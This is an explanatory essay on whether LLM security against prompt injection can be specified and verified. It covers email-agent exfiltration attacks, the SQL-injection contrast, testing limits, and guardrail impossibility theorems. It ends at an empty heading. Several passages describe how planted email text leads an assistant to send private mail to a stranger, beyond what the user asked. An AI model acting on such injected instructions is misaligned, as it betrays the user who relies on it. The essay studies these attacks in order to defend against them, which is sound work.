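# Verifying the absence of prompt injection: how security requirements for language models can and cannot be tested

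## Prompt injection, security requirements and verification

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that predicts how a text is likely to continue. Text from a less trusted source, such as a web page or a stranger's email, makes the model act against the instructions of a more trusted one, such as the company that built the product or the person using it. Buyers and security teams would like to specify that a product is secure against such attacks and then verify it. Whether they can depends on what goes wrong in an injection and what counts as verification.

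### One email, step by step

An email assistant that reads a user's inbox and can search, draft and send mail is an example of an agent, a language model connected to tools so that its outputs cause actions. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, agents run in a loop. Ordinary software sends the model a prompt and reads the output. If the output names a tool and the inputs for it, the software calls that tool and puts the result into the next prompt.

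Suppose the user asks for a summary of today's mail. The software puts this request after the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, including one to send mail only when the user asks. The model first outputs a call to the search tool. The software runs the search and adds a dozen emails to the context, the text from which the model computes its next output. One email comes from a stranger, and part of it is written as a request to the assistant. The model treats that part as an instruction and outputs a call to the send tool that would send the contents of another email to the stranger. The call is well formed and the assistant has permission to send mail, so the software carries it out. The stranger can do this with the user's email address and no password, and the user may see only an ordinary summary.

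The failure does not need an attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) simulated an email client with Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model. They told the model never to act on requests in emails and asked only for a summary. When one of the emails, a friendly note about a team event, asked its recipient to confirm receipt, the model called the send function.

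Commercial products have failed in the same way when an attacker was involved. In January 2026 the software developer Simon Willison, who collects such cases on his blog, described one in Superhuman AI, an email product. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, an untrusted email in the inbox led the assistant to send the contents of dozens of other messages, including medical and financial ones, to a form the attacker controlled. Superhuman has since fixed the vulnerability.

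### Why the model can act on the wrong text

Developers label the parts of a prompt. According to *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), the input is a sequence of messages, each with a role such as system, user or tool, and the model should rank system instructions above user instructions, and user instructions above anything a tool returns. But before the model computes anything, the software turns all the messages, including their role labels, into one sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Text from a stranger's email and text from the system prompt then go through the same computation, and no part of the model checks which tokens may be treated as instructions.

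Providers instead train models to follow the ranking because, according to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), constraints written into a prompt come with no guarantee against adversarial text. *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with extra training in resolving conflicts between sources of instruction also resisted prompt injection better than the original. But this training only strengthens the model's tendency to follow the ranking. The model can still fail on inputs unlike those in its training data, and attackers have an incentive to look for such inputs.

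In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to tell which role label a piece of text carried. The training text was identical under every label, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label itself. The researchers then relabelled user messages from real conversations as tool output. Across four open models, the probes' reading of "user" for these messages stayed between 76 and 88 per cent. It should have fallen to about zero if the labels governed how the model represents a text's source. The messages still sounded like a user, and this affected the model's representation more than the label did.

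The probe results also tracked behaviour. In 1,000 injection attempts against an agent, all built around the same command, 2 per cent succeeded in the group where the command scored lowest as user text on the probes, and 70 per cent in the group where it scored highest. The four probed models are mid-sized (20 to 120 billion parameters), and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work, so the percentages may not apply to the assistants that most people use. The mechanism is more likely to apply, since larger models also take their input as one stream.

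It is possible to say exactly what is missing. Zverev and colleagues treat a model *g* as a function of two inputs, an instruction *s* and some data *d*. They add a small extra task *x*, once to the data and once to the instruction, and compare the outputs:

sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

Here D measures the difference between two distributions of outputs, and E averages over many combinations of *s*, *d* and *x*. A model that kept the two inputs apart would score high, because it would carry out the extra task in one position and only process it in the other. A model that joined its two inputs into one text would score zero, because it would receive the same text both times.

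For real models they used a simpler measure. They took the extra tasks that a model carried out when the tasks were in the instruction, and calculated the share that it ignored when they were in the data. Nine models of the time scored between 13 and 73 per cent. A carefully chosen prompt raised GPT-4's score from 21 to 95 per cent, but it still acted on hundreds of tasks that it should have treated as data. These models and their scores are long out of date, but the definition still applies, and it also shows where a remedy might be applied.

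*ASIDE* (2025) builds the distinction between instructions and data into the model's architecture. An ordinary model turns a given token into the same list of numbers, its embedding, whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens, so the same token has a different embedding in data than in an instruction. Models built this way scored better at separating the two, even without dedicated safety training. An attacker cannot forge the rotation by writing in a certain style, which is an advantage over labels made of tokens. However, the model must still learn through training how to use the signal.

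### The contrast with SQL injection

Prompt injection resembles an older problem called SQL injection. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. If a program carelessly builds each query by pasting a visitor's input into the text of the command, a visitor can type SQL instead of a name and change what the command does. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder in it, and sends the value separately. The database parses the command before it handles the value, so the value can only be stored or compared, whatever characters it contains.

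Keeping command and value apart in every query prevents injection without anyone having to recognise hostile input. A reviewer can read the code, confirm that every query does this, and conclude that no input value will be run as a command, including inputs no one has thought of yet.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, argues that it is dangerous to expect the cure for SQL injection to work for prompt injection. A database engine handles commands and values differently by design, but a language model has no such difference to enforce, "only ever 'next token'". Training a model to rank its sources, marking the data for it and scanning for attacks all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. The post concludes that prompt injection may never be fully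 mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, instead compares prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem. A confused deputy is a component tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them, much as the stranger used the assistant's permission to send mail. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so the sensible aim is to make attacks rarer and less damaging, and to keep such models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

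The claim about the future is a judgement, which the post hedges with "a good chance". It rests on how current models work, and ASIDE is a reason not to assume that their architecture is fixed. But part of the contrast would remain even with a better architecture. A programmer who writes a parameterised query knows in advance which gap holds a value. The programmer of an email assistant can't know in advance which text the assistant should treat as instructions, because that depends on what the user means. A user may well write "do what Priya asks in her last message", and the assistant should then act on a request inside an email.

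### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The stranger's email is a case of indirect prompt injection, in which the attack arrives through content that the system reads while working. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in. NIST distinguishes the two by what the attacker can do. A direct attacker has "query access" to the model, while an indirect one has "resource control", the power to change something that the model will read. A direct attacker is working against the company that runs the assistant, but the victim of an indirect attack is often the user, who has done nothing unusual.

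Jailbreaking overlaps with prompt injection, and usage has shifted. An older edition of *LLM01*, an entry in OWASP's widely used list of security risks in language-model applications, gave jailbreaking as another name for direct prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025) defines it as one form of prompt injection, in which the model disregards its safety protocols entirely. NIST defines a jailbreak by its purpose, as a direct attack meant to get around restrictions on what the model may output.

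A user who talks the email assistant into writing a convincing fraud letter, which the model's maker trained it to refuse, has jailbroken it, while a user who gets it to ignore the operator's instruction against mass mailings has carried out a direct injection. Safety training could make a model very good at refusing requests like the fraud letter, and the model could still forward the inbox to a stranger when an incoming email tells it to, because forwarding an email is harmless when the right person asks for it. Jailbreak tests therefore provide little evidence about indirect injection, which is the main danger for an assistant that reads other people's mail.

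### The same input can give different outcomes

A language model does not compute one reply. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, the software draws one of them, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This drawing is called sampling. The probability of a whole output is the product of the steps:

P(output) = p(t₁ | input) × p(t₂ | input, t₁) × p(t₃ | input, t₁, t₂) × …

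The first few tokens the model samples can determine the rest of its output. If they begin a call to the send tool, the model is likely to complete that call, whereas if they begin a summary, it will probably go on to write the summary. The same email, in the same inbox and under the same request, can therefore cause a leak on one run and not on the next.

Suppose that a particular email triggers the send tool in 2 per cent of runs. A tester who tries it ten times has about an 82 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing only harmless runs, and so will most likely classify the email as harmless. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the entry for prompt injection in a public catalogue of software flaws, therefore advises developers to run the same test case several times, and to test again whenever the model or its weights change. The advice is good, but its stated purpose, to ensure that the bad behaviour "is not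 possible", is overambitious, because repeated runs can estimate how often a behaviour occurs but cannot show that its probability is zero.

Developers can turn the randomness off, so that the software always takes the most probable token. This makes runs largely repeatable, which helps testers. It does much less to hinder an attacker, who can change a word in the email and get a new computation.

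### Requirement, threat model, verification

A requirement is a statement of what a system must do or be, and engineers conventionally mark it with the word "shall". One example is "The assistant shall show the sender's address beside each summary", and anyone can see on the screen whether a given summary complies. Security requirements tend to be negative requirements, under which something must never happen, whatever an attacker does.

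The phrase "whatever an attacker does" is too broad to work with until a threat model limits it. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and controls, and how much effort they can put in. For the email assistant, it might describe a stranger who wants private mail, knows which product the user has, controls the text of any email sent to that user, and can make a few thousand attempts. Small changes to this description matter. If the stranger also buys a subscription, they gain what NIST calls query access in addition to resource control, and can rehearse against a private copy of the assistant before sending the user anything.

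A public challenge from 2026 shows how much a result depends on the threat model. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret from his own assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, by sending it email. Some 2,000 people made about 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. Willison takes this as a sign that the laboratories' training has made injection much harder, but he still would not deploy such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed. The challenge tested the assistant only against volunteers sending email, so its result does not extend to a threat model that includes a paid team with months to work.

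Verification means producing evidence that a system meets a stated requirement. Reviewers can get this evidence by testing the system or by reading its design. Reading the design works better for SQL injection because reviewers can check that the code uses parameterised queries, but the model inside the email assistant contains no comparable rule for them to check.

A customer could write into a contract that "the assistant shall be secure against prompt injection." This requirement has no threat model and does not specify which outcomes would count as a breach. Forwarding private mail to a stranger surely would, but a summary that an email has slanted in its sender's favour is debatable. Read literally, the requirement covers every email that anyone could write.

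## Why tests can refute "secure against prompt injection" but not confirm it

In logical form, the contract's requirement that the assistant shall be secure against prompt injection reads:

for every *x* in *A*, and every run *r* of *S* on *x*: not *V*(*r*)

*A* is the set of inputs that the attacker can supply, and *S* is the system. A run lasts from the user's request to the assistant's last action, and *V*(*r*) is true when run *r* contains a violation. The formula covers every run as well as every input because sampling can make the same email cause a violation in one run but not in another.

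### What the requirement leaves unstated

The contract does not define *A*, *S* or *V*. A buyer might take *A* to be the emails that a stranger could send, but a bribed employee of the email provider might also be able to alter messages from the user's own colleagues. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) point out that bribing an insider is one of the simplest ways to steal confidential information. Because the contract does not specify the attacker's powers, it is unclear whether the supplier has promised anything about these altered messages.

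A product name does not identify *S* either. The possible runs depend on the model, the system prompt, the tools and their permissions, and the sampling settings, and the supplier can change any of these in an update. A test result applies to the configuration the testers used. If the supplier later lets the assistant open web pages, *A* grows too, because anyone who controls a page can supply input.

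*V* causes the most trouble, and the published definitions of prompt injection do not settle it. According to OWASP, an injection occurs when prompts alter a model's behaviour or output "in unintended ways". MITRE defines the weakness by its cause, which is that the product builds its prompts so that the model fails to distinguish user input from the developer's directives. NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which presupposes an attacker. The friendly note that led Phi-3 to call the send function fits OWASP's definition, since nobody intended the call, but has no obvious place in NIST's scheme.

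### Hard cases

Suppose the user tells the assistant to do what Priya's email asks, and the assistant sends her the July sales figures she requested. This is not an attack. MITRE's definition fits the case poorly, because the user has told the model to treat a piece of input as a directive. OWASP's definition fits it well unless the email also asks for her colleagues' salaries. The user may have wanted the assistant to do everything the email asks, or may not have read that far.

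OWASP's definition does not specify whose intentions count. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), an article on the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list, refers to what the application developer did not intend. But the developer in this example only told the assistant to send mail when the user asks, and has no view on salaries. Saltzer and Kaashoek have a better criterion for private data. They call a release of information unauthorised when it goes against the intent of the person who controls the information. This identifies the user as the right person to ask, but the user may never have formed an intention about salaries.

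An email can also do harm without containing any instructions. For example, a sender may falsely write that Thursday's meeting is cancelled, and the assistant may include this in its summary. MITRE's definition does not cover this case, because the email contains no directive that the model could confuse with the developer's. OWASP's wording could cover it, because the email changed the output in a way that only the sender wanted. But that broad reading would require the assistant to detect lies, which a human secretary cannot do reliably either.

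It seems more reasonable to exclude misinformation from *V* and to require separately that summaries attribute each claim to its sender. But this also excludes cases where misinformation leads the assistant to act wrongly. If the user has asked it to tell everyone about changes to the week's meetings, the false statement will make it send a dozen mistaken messages without any injected instruction.

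Suppose a stranger's email asks the assistant to forward the user's messages. The assistant forwards nothing, and its summary mentions the request. The summary is accurate and probably useful, but a crude success check that looks for the attacker's words in the output would record a successful attack. An attack can still succeed by changing only the text of the output. In one of MITRE's examples, a program that explains the difference between two software flaws also produces a poem about a parrot, because someone slipped that request into the input.

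The poem is harmless text, but it is still the result of an injection. An injection succeeds when the model carries out the request instead of describing it, and the output sometimes does not show which happened. If an email asks for a certain telephone number to appear in the summary, the model may write the same summary whether it is reporting what the email says or following its instruction.

The same difficulty arises with tools, where more is at stake. Two runs may end in the same call, which sends the March contract to an accountant. In one run, the user asked the assistant to send it. In the other, the user asked only for a summary, and the instruction to send the contract came from an email. Only the second run is a violation, so *V* must depend on the whole run, and in particular on whose instruction caused the action. A requirement based only on the action, such as "the assistant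 shall never send the contract to anyone", would be easier to check but would forbid actions the user wants.

Testers can often tell why the assistant sent the contract, because they write both the user's request and the email. They can remove the injected request, run the assistant several more times and see whether it still sends the contract. In ordinary use nobody has this comparison, and only the user knows what they meant.

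Even a careful definition of *V* may omit something, because some behaviour looks like a security flaw only in hindsight. Böhme (2024) makes this point in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* with the example of Markup, an image-cropping tool that Google introduced with Android 9 in 2018. In 2023 researchers found that Markup only marked the unwanted part of a picture as cropped and left the data in the file. Someone who had shared a photograph of a credit card with the number cropped out had therefore also shared the number.

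### The argument, premise by premise

If the buyer and supplier agree on *A*, *S* and *V*, one recorded run with a violation is in principle enough to refute the requirement, because the requirement is false if some *x* in *A* has some run *r* for which *V*(*r*) is true. Without that agreement, the requirement is too vague to confirm and also hard to refute, because the supplier can dispute any such record by replying that the attacker had more access than anyone assumed, that the version is out of date, or that a slanted summary is not a violation.

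To confirm the requirement, testers would have to show that no such run exists. But they can try only finitely many emails, each finitely many times, so many emails remain untested. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token message, roughly one sentence, has 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible forms. A tester who had tried a billion messages a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁷ of them.

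Most of these messages are gibberish, but they could still be attacks. OWASP notes that injected text need not be readable or even visible to a person, as long as the model processes it. Leaving out the gibberish would not help much anyway. If a writer had only ten sensible choices for each token, there would still be 10²⁰ messages, and trying a million per second would take about three million years.

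So the requirement can be false even if every test has passed. Passing tests might still make it very probable, but only if what testers learn from the emails they tried carries over to the emails they did not try. With parameterised queries, test results do carry over to untried inputs, but no known rule predicts how a language model will respond when one word of an email changes.

An assistant could meet the requirement without anyone being able to know it. In a draft textbook on computer security, Schneider (2007) says that a trustworthy system must do what users expect and nothing unexpected, and must also come with "some compelling basis" for believing that it does. The argument about tests concerns the second condition.

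### From Dijkstra to Herley

Dijkstra (1970) made the same argument about testing in *Notes on Structured Programming*, beginning with a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones a program would need.

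A sample of multiplications could miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly show a mechanism is correct without using its internal structure. His famous remark that tests can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none follows from this argument, and it was a reason to write programs whose structure people could reason about.

Dijkstra's multiplier had no adversary, but Saltzer and Kaashoek consider systems that have one, and they call security a negative goal. They contrast "Alice can read file x" with "Lucifer cannot read file x". A designer can test the first by asking Alice to read the file, and if it fails later, Alice will complain. For the second, the designer has to check every way Lucifer might read the file, and Lucifer has no reason to report a success. The email assistant has the same problem. Users will complain if a summary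 is missing, but a user whose mail has leaked may still get a good summary and not notice the leak.

Saltzer and Kaashoek also describe a system as a graph whose nodes are states and whose links are possible steps between them. The designer has to block every path from the current state to a bad one, because an attacker needs only one. In the email assistant, the direct path runs from a hostile email to the send tool. A longer path runs through the draft tool, if an email leads the assistant to put private information into a draft that the user later sends without reading closely. A test that ends when the assistant finishes its summary will miss this second path.

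The record of ordinary software supports pessimism about whether tests can confirm security. Saltzer and Kaashoek report that testers have broken into many different systems during penetration exercises. In their view, the usual honest answer to whether a system is secure is that nobody knows of any remaining holes, but some certainly exist.

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) applies the asymmetry to security experts' advice. Let *Y* be the set of systems that will avoid bad outcomes. A break-in shows that a system is outside *Y*, but no observation can show that a system is in *Y*, because a bad outcome may still happen later. The claim that a control *X* is necessary means that every system in *Y* has *X*. Only a system in *Y* without *X* could refute this claim, and nobody can refute it because nobody can observe that a system is in *Y*.

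Suppose a vendor claims that every email assistant needs a guard that scans incoming mail. A company that has operated without one for years does not refute this claim, because an attack may still succeed tomorrow. Likewise, Herley mentions using a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which does not refute the rule that passwords must be longer. However, a single attack that gets past the guard would refute the claim that a guard is sufficient.

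Controls therefore accumulate, because new attacks can justify adding one but no observation can justify removing one. They can even become impossible to follow. For example, using a different password for each account is enough to stop a breach of one from affecting the others. But Herley reports that someone with 100 accounts and a random 40-bit password for each would have to remember 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 places of pi. The makers of an email assistant could likewise end up with a guard, a monitor, a second model to review the first and a confirmation box before every message, and no evidence that would justify dropping any of them.

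The weaker claim that a control improves security often has the same defect. If assistants with and without a guard have equally few incidents, the guard's supporters can reply that it makes no difference until an attack occurs, or that the attack is too rare for the study to detect. Herley calculates that if an attack hits one user in a million each year, a study would probably have to follow millions of users for several years.

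His remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which the control should make an observable difference. For example, "a guard improves security" could become "when these 1,000 attack emails arrive, assistants with the guard leak private mail less often than those without it". An experiment can contradict this claim, but it cannot establish that real attackers will send similar emails, which remains a separate assumption.

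Part of Herley's argument depends on the future being open-ended. People could check in 2028 whether any violation occurred in 2027, if they can recognise one, which the hard cases make doubtful. But the contract's requirement covers what could happen with any input in *A*, including emails that nobody ever sends, so even a year known to be free of violations would not confirm it. Herley also considers this version of security and concludes that nobody can observe that something cannot happen.

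### Exhaustive testing, proof and induction

Dijkstra's remark has exceptions. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input if there are only finitely many. Faster machines make this practical for more functions. A machine that does a billion multiplications a second would finish Dijkstra's 2⁵⁴ multiplications in about seven months.

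Developers can also make an input space small on purpose. In MITRE's example of the program that compares two software flaws, the suggested repair is to reject any input that isn't formatted as a catalogue number. If the program accepted only numbers from a list of 1,000, a developer could turn off the randomness and test all one million possible pairs. Developers can't test the whole email assistant this way, because it must read whatever people write, but they could test a component that receives only "urgent" or "not urgent" from the model.

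Dijkstra recommended proof, which, unlike testing, can cover infinitely many cases. Undecidability results limit what any automatic method can prove about all programs, but engineers have proved security properties of particular programs. One example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. According to Böhme, it has 8,700 lines of code, and its verification took 200,000 lines of proof. Researchers proved that it keeps information confidential, but four years later an attack called Spectre violated that guarantee. Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and starting on them early, and small timing differences can reveal secret data. The proof had not required running times to be independent of secrets, because nobody had known that this mattered.

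A proof thus establishes a stated property of a model of the system, under stated assumptions. Herley adds that observation can expose only some false assumptions. If a proof assumes that attackers cannot perform some calculation and one of them does, the successful attack reveals the error. If it assumes that attackers can obtain some file when they cannot, no observation will reveal the mistake, and the defenders will keep maintaining protection they may not need.

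Proof is still useful. Böhme counts seL4 among the most secure systems in existence, partly because the work of proving removes many bugs. For the email assistant, there is no complete property to prove, because nobody has a formal definition of *V* that captures whose instruction caused an action and what the user meant. Engineers can define narrower properties of the software around the model, so proofs of those properties are possible.

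Another objection is that the argument would rule out all empirical knowledge, since such knowledge always goes beyond the observed cases. *dijkstra was only partially correct about testing* (2019) compares the tester to a physicist who drops an apple. Physicists cannot drop every apple, but they still conclude that apples fall. Similarly, people board aircraft that engineers have not tested in every possible gust of wind.

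The objection is right that certainty is the wrong standard. But the physicist's inference works because the next apple resembles those already dropped and nobody chose it for its failure to fall, whereas an attacker chooses an email because it may succeed. Suppose that one in a billion of the emails a user normally receives would make the assistant leak. A user who gets 100 emails a day would wait about 27,000 years, on average, to receive one by accident. An attacker who has found one by testing emails on a private copy of the assistant can send it immediately. The failure rate in ordinary use is the same in both cases, so it doesn't measure how hard such an email is to find.

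Failed attempts to find an attack can be evidence of security. In *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, a reply to Herley, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier agrees that nobody can call an encryption algorithm secure. Cryptographers can say that many clever people have spent many hours trying to break it and failed, though a cleverer person with more time might succeed. This is good evidence, and people trust their bank accounts to algorithms tested this way. Such evidence is harder to collect for an email assistant, because its supplier may replace the model several times a year, whereas a published encryption algorithm stays the same while experts attack it for decades.

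### Improving security claims through counterexamples

Even if claims of security can only be refuted, engineers can use the refutations to improve security. Böhme proposes a method for this called vulnerability-guided hardening. The idea comes from the philosophers Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories improve through attempts to refute them, and Imre Lakatos, who argued the same about mathematical theorems. Engineers protect software with some technique, look for an attack that succeeds anyway, repair the software, and find out why the technique missed the attack. They then change the technique to handle the most general version of the attack they can, and look for another attack.

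This method differs from ordinary patching because it includes changing the technique. Suppose testers find an email that gets the assistant to leak private information through a draft, and the assistant's monitor inspects only the send tool. The supplier could block that email and close the case. Under Böhme's method, the supplier would also ask why the monitor missed it, extend the monitor to drafts, and check whether any other tool goes uninspected.

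Even after engineers complete a formal proof, Böhme would have them attack the real system and use each successful attack to correct the assumptions, the list of required properties or the proof tools. In response to Spectre, they would have added a timing property to seL4's specification.

Böhme (2025), in *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All*, advises researchers to report how they searched for counterexamples and failed to find any, instead of asserting that a defence is effective. He argues that improving a defence from 99 to 100 per cent on a benchmark does not show whether it will stop future attacks. A product with many publicly known flaws may even be more secure than one with none, if the known flaws were found through a thorough search.

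Because the search for flaws depends on incentives, Böhme recommends bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report them. If a company offers a large sum and nobody claims it, the company learns that its product is at least as secure as the sum suggests, but only if capable people know about the offer and have no better one. Böhme reports that brokers have paid $2.5 to 3 million for a complete set of attacks on a phone, so an unclaimed $10,000 bounty on a phone would be weak evidence that the phone is secure.

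Two doubts remain about applying the method to language models. Developers who train a model on a successful attack cannot see which other attacks the training prevents, whereas programmers can often see from ordinary code that a fix covers every case of a bug. The training may also change how the model responds to other emails. If it does, some of the earlier failures to find an attack no longer count, because they concern a different *S*. Repairs to the software around the model, such as the extended monitor, avoid this problem.

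The other doubt, which comes from Herley's argument, is that defences could accumulate as he describes, because each round of hardening can add controls and the procedure never removes any. Böhme partly answers this by asking engineers to extend existing defences rather than invent a new one for each attack, which would limit the number of controls. To find out whether a control is still worth keeping, the supplier would need to run Herley's kind of experiment, with attacks chosen in advance and one group of runs with the control on and another with it off.

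## What the impossibility theorems prove and leave open

Tests cannot confirm that an email assistant is secure, but its supplier might still be able to build a guard that stops every attack. Between 2023 and 2026, several research groups published theorems that seem to rule out such a guard. Each theorem depends on assumptions about the model, the guard and what makes a text forbidden, and most of these assumptions fit prompt injection poorly.

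### Decidability

A set of texts is decidable if some algorithm can determine in finitely many steps whether any given text belongs to the set. For example, the set of texts that contain the phrase "wire transfer" is decidable, because an algorithm can search each text from start to end for the phrase.

Some precisely defined sets are undecidable. The standard example, which goes back to Alan Turing in the 1930s, is the set of programs that eventually halt. Suppose an algorithm could always predict whether a program halts. A programmer could then write a program that applies the algorithm to its own code and does the opposite of the prediction. The algorithm would be wrong about that program, so no such algorithm exists. Running a program does not settle the question either, since a program that is still running after a year may still halt later.

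The same problem affects policies about what programs do. Suppose the assistant can write scripts for its user, and the policy forbids scripts that delete mail. For any program Q, the assistant could write a script that simulates Q and then, if Q halts, empties the inbox. This script deletes mail exactly when Q halts, so an algorithm that could always tell whether a script deletes mail would also solve Turing's halting problem. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, use this method to prove that any policy that judges programs only by their actions is undecidable, unless it forbids all programs or none. Their proof adapts Rice's theorem of 1953, which covers the results that programs return.

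### When a perfect guard exists

Amer and colleagues treat a language model as a function *G*(*u*, *r*), which gives the output for prompt *u* when seed *r* fixes the model's random choices. They call the model full if every finite string is the output for some prompt and seed. A policy is a set *B* of forbidden outputs. A guard is an algorithm that receives the prompt and the output, then either blocks or passes the output. A sound guard blocks every forbidden output, a permissive guard passes every permitted one, and an exact guard does both.

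Their Theorem 1 is that a full model has an exact guard if and only if *B* is decidable.

If an algorithm decides *B*, the guard can run it on each output and block the members of *B*. Conversely, if an exact guard exists, an algorithm can use it to decide whether any text *w* is in *B*. The algorithm tries all pairs of prompt and seed in a fixed order until the model outputs *w*, which must happen because the model is full. It then gives the guard *w* and the prompt that produced it, and the guard's verdict is correct because the guard is exact.

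If *B* is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. Otherwise a programmer could correct the finitely many mistakes with a table, and the result would be an algorithm that decides *B*. A sound guard never passes a forbidden output, so all of its mistakes are permitted outputs that it blocks. Using a second language model as the guard does not help, since it is also an algorithm. Randomness does not help either, because for an undecidable policy, any guard that tosses coins is wrong at least half the time on some output.

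They also prove that if a policy forbids infinitely many strings, no algorithm can read the code of any given guard for a full model and decide whether the guard is sound. This holds even for a policy that bans a single phrase. For any program Q, one can write a guard that passes a text exactly when Q halts within as many steps as the text has characters. If Q never halts, the guard blocks everything and is sound. If Q halts, the guard passes every sufficiently long text, including forbidden ones. An algorithm that could check every guard would therefore solve the halting problem. Reviewers can still prove that a particular guard is sound, and the proof is easy for a guard that searches for one phrase.

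### Limits of the theorem

Theorem 1 rules out a guard that stops all forbidden outputs and passes everything else. Stopping all forbidden outputs is still possible, because a guard that blocks every output is useless but sound for any policy.

The impossibility result also doesn't apply directly to any product on sale. Real models stop at a length limit, so they have finitely many possible outputs. Every finite set is decidable because an algorithm can contain a list of its members, so an exact guard exists for any fixed policy on such a model's outputs. Building that guard may still be impractical, because the list could be far too long to write down and someone would have to find out what belongs on it. Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the right guard for every length limit, but they do not claim that the guard for a particular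 system must require a lot of computation.

The infinitely many mistakes may also be on texts that hardly ever occur. For any probability distribution over outputs and any small positive number δ, some finite set of outputs has a total probability above 1 − δ. A guard that passes the permitted outputs in this set and blocks everything else never passes a forbidden output, and it blocks a permitted one with probability below δ. So the theorem puts no positive lower limit on a guard's average error. It does rule out a general promise that better engineering will perfectly enforce any policy about meaning or effects, whatever the model can write.

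### Vassilev's argument from Gödel

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, applies this idea to guardrails. In NIST's announcement the next month, Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the institute, concludes that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". NIST uses the result to argue for continual searching and updating.

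His proof begins with the infinite set Γ of prompts that a policy blocks, and with a checker that accepts a statement only if it comes with a valid proof. For a number *n* and a prompt *x* in Γ, he considers this statement:

*T*(*x*): every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits.

There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so *T*(*x*) is true for infinitely many *x*. A program could search all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first *x* for which the checker accepts a proof of *T*(*x*). It would have to contain *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits (20 bits if *n* is a million), and a fixed amount of other code. If *n* is large enough, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits. Any *x* it output would therefore have a program shorter than *n* bits, which contradicts the proof of *T*(*x*). So the program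 never finds a proof, and *T*(*x*) is true but unprovable for infinitely many prompts.

This is a version of a theorem about program length that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Vassilev infers from it that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that doesn't follow, because a guardrail can block a prompt without computing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Besides, every *x* in the proof comes from Γ, which he defines as the set of prompts that the policy classifies as unacceptable and blocks.

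The theorem cannot show that perfect guardrails are impossible, because it also holds for systems that have them. Consider a policy of blocking every prompt. Its Γ is infinite, so the theorem applies and *T*(*x*) is unprovable for infinitely many prompts, yet nothing gets past the guardrail. The theorem also applies to a policy of blocking all prompts that contain "wire transfer", which a single rule enforces without error on infinitely many prompts.

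Replacing *T*(*x*) with "*x* violates the policy" could repair the argument. Vassilev gives an example close to this before the proof but does not use it there. He would then have to show that some true statements of this form are unprovable. For a policy that bans a phrase, they are all provable, so he would need a further assumption about the policy, much as Amer and colleagues need undecidability.

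Vassilev's second version covers real systems, whose context windows limit the length of a prompt. This makes Γ finite, and the proof has two cases. In one, short programs output all the blocked prompts, so *T*(*x*) is false for every *x*. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker accepts no proof of *T*(*x*). But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot verify, and the checker is working properly when it rejects *T*(*x*), which is false here.

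In the other case, some blocked prompt has no short program, and Vassilev lets *n* grow until the search program is shorter than *n* bits. But *n* cannot grow without limit here, because a program can always contain a prompt and print it. Once *n* is larger than the longest such program, *T*(*x*) is false for every blocked prompt. Context windows are large enough that some intermediate *n* may make the argument work, but the conclusion would still be about program length. And when Γ is finite, a list of its members would be a perfect guardrail in principle. Vassilev is right that no organisation could go through every prompt that fits in a context window, but this is the familiar argument about exhaustive testing and does not depend on Gödel's work.

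Nobody seems to have published a technical reply to the proof, and Amer and colleagues do not cite it. Its conclusion may well be true of today's assistants. The reason to believe it is that attackers keep finding prompts that work. That evidence is also enough to justify the institute's advice.

### Coded messages

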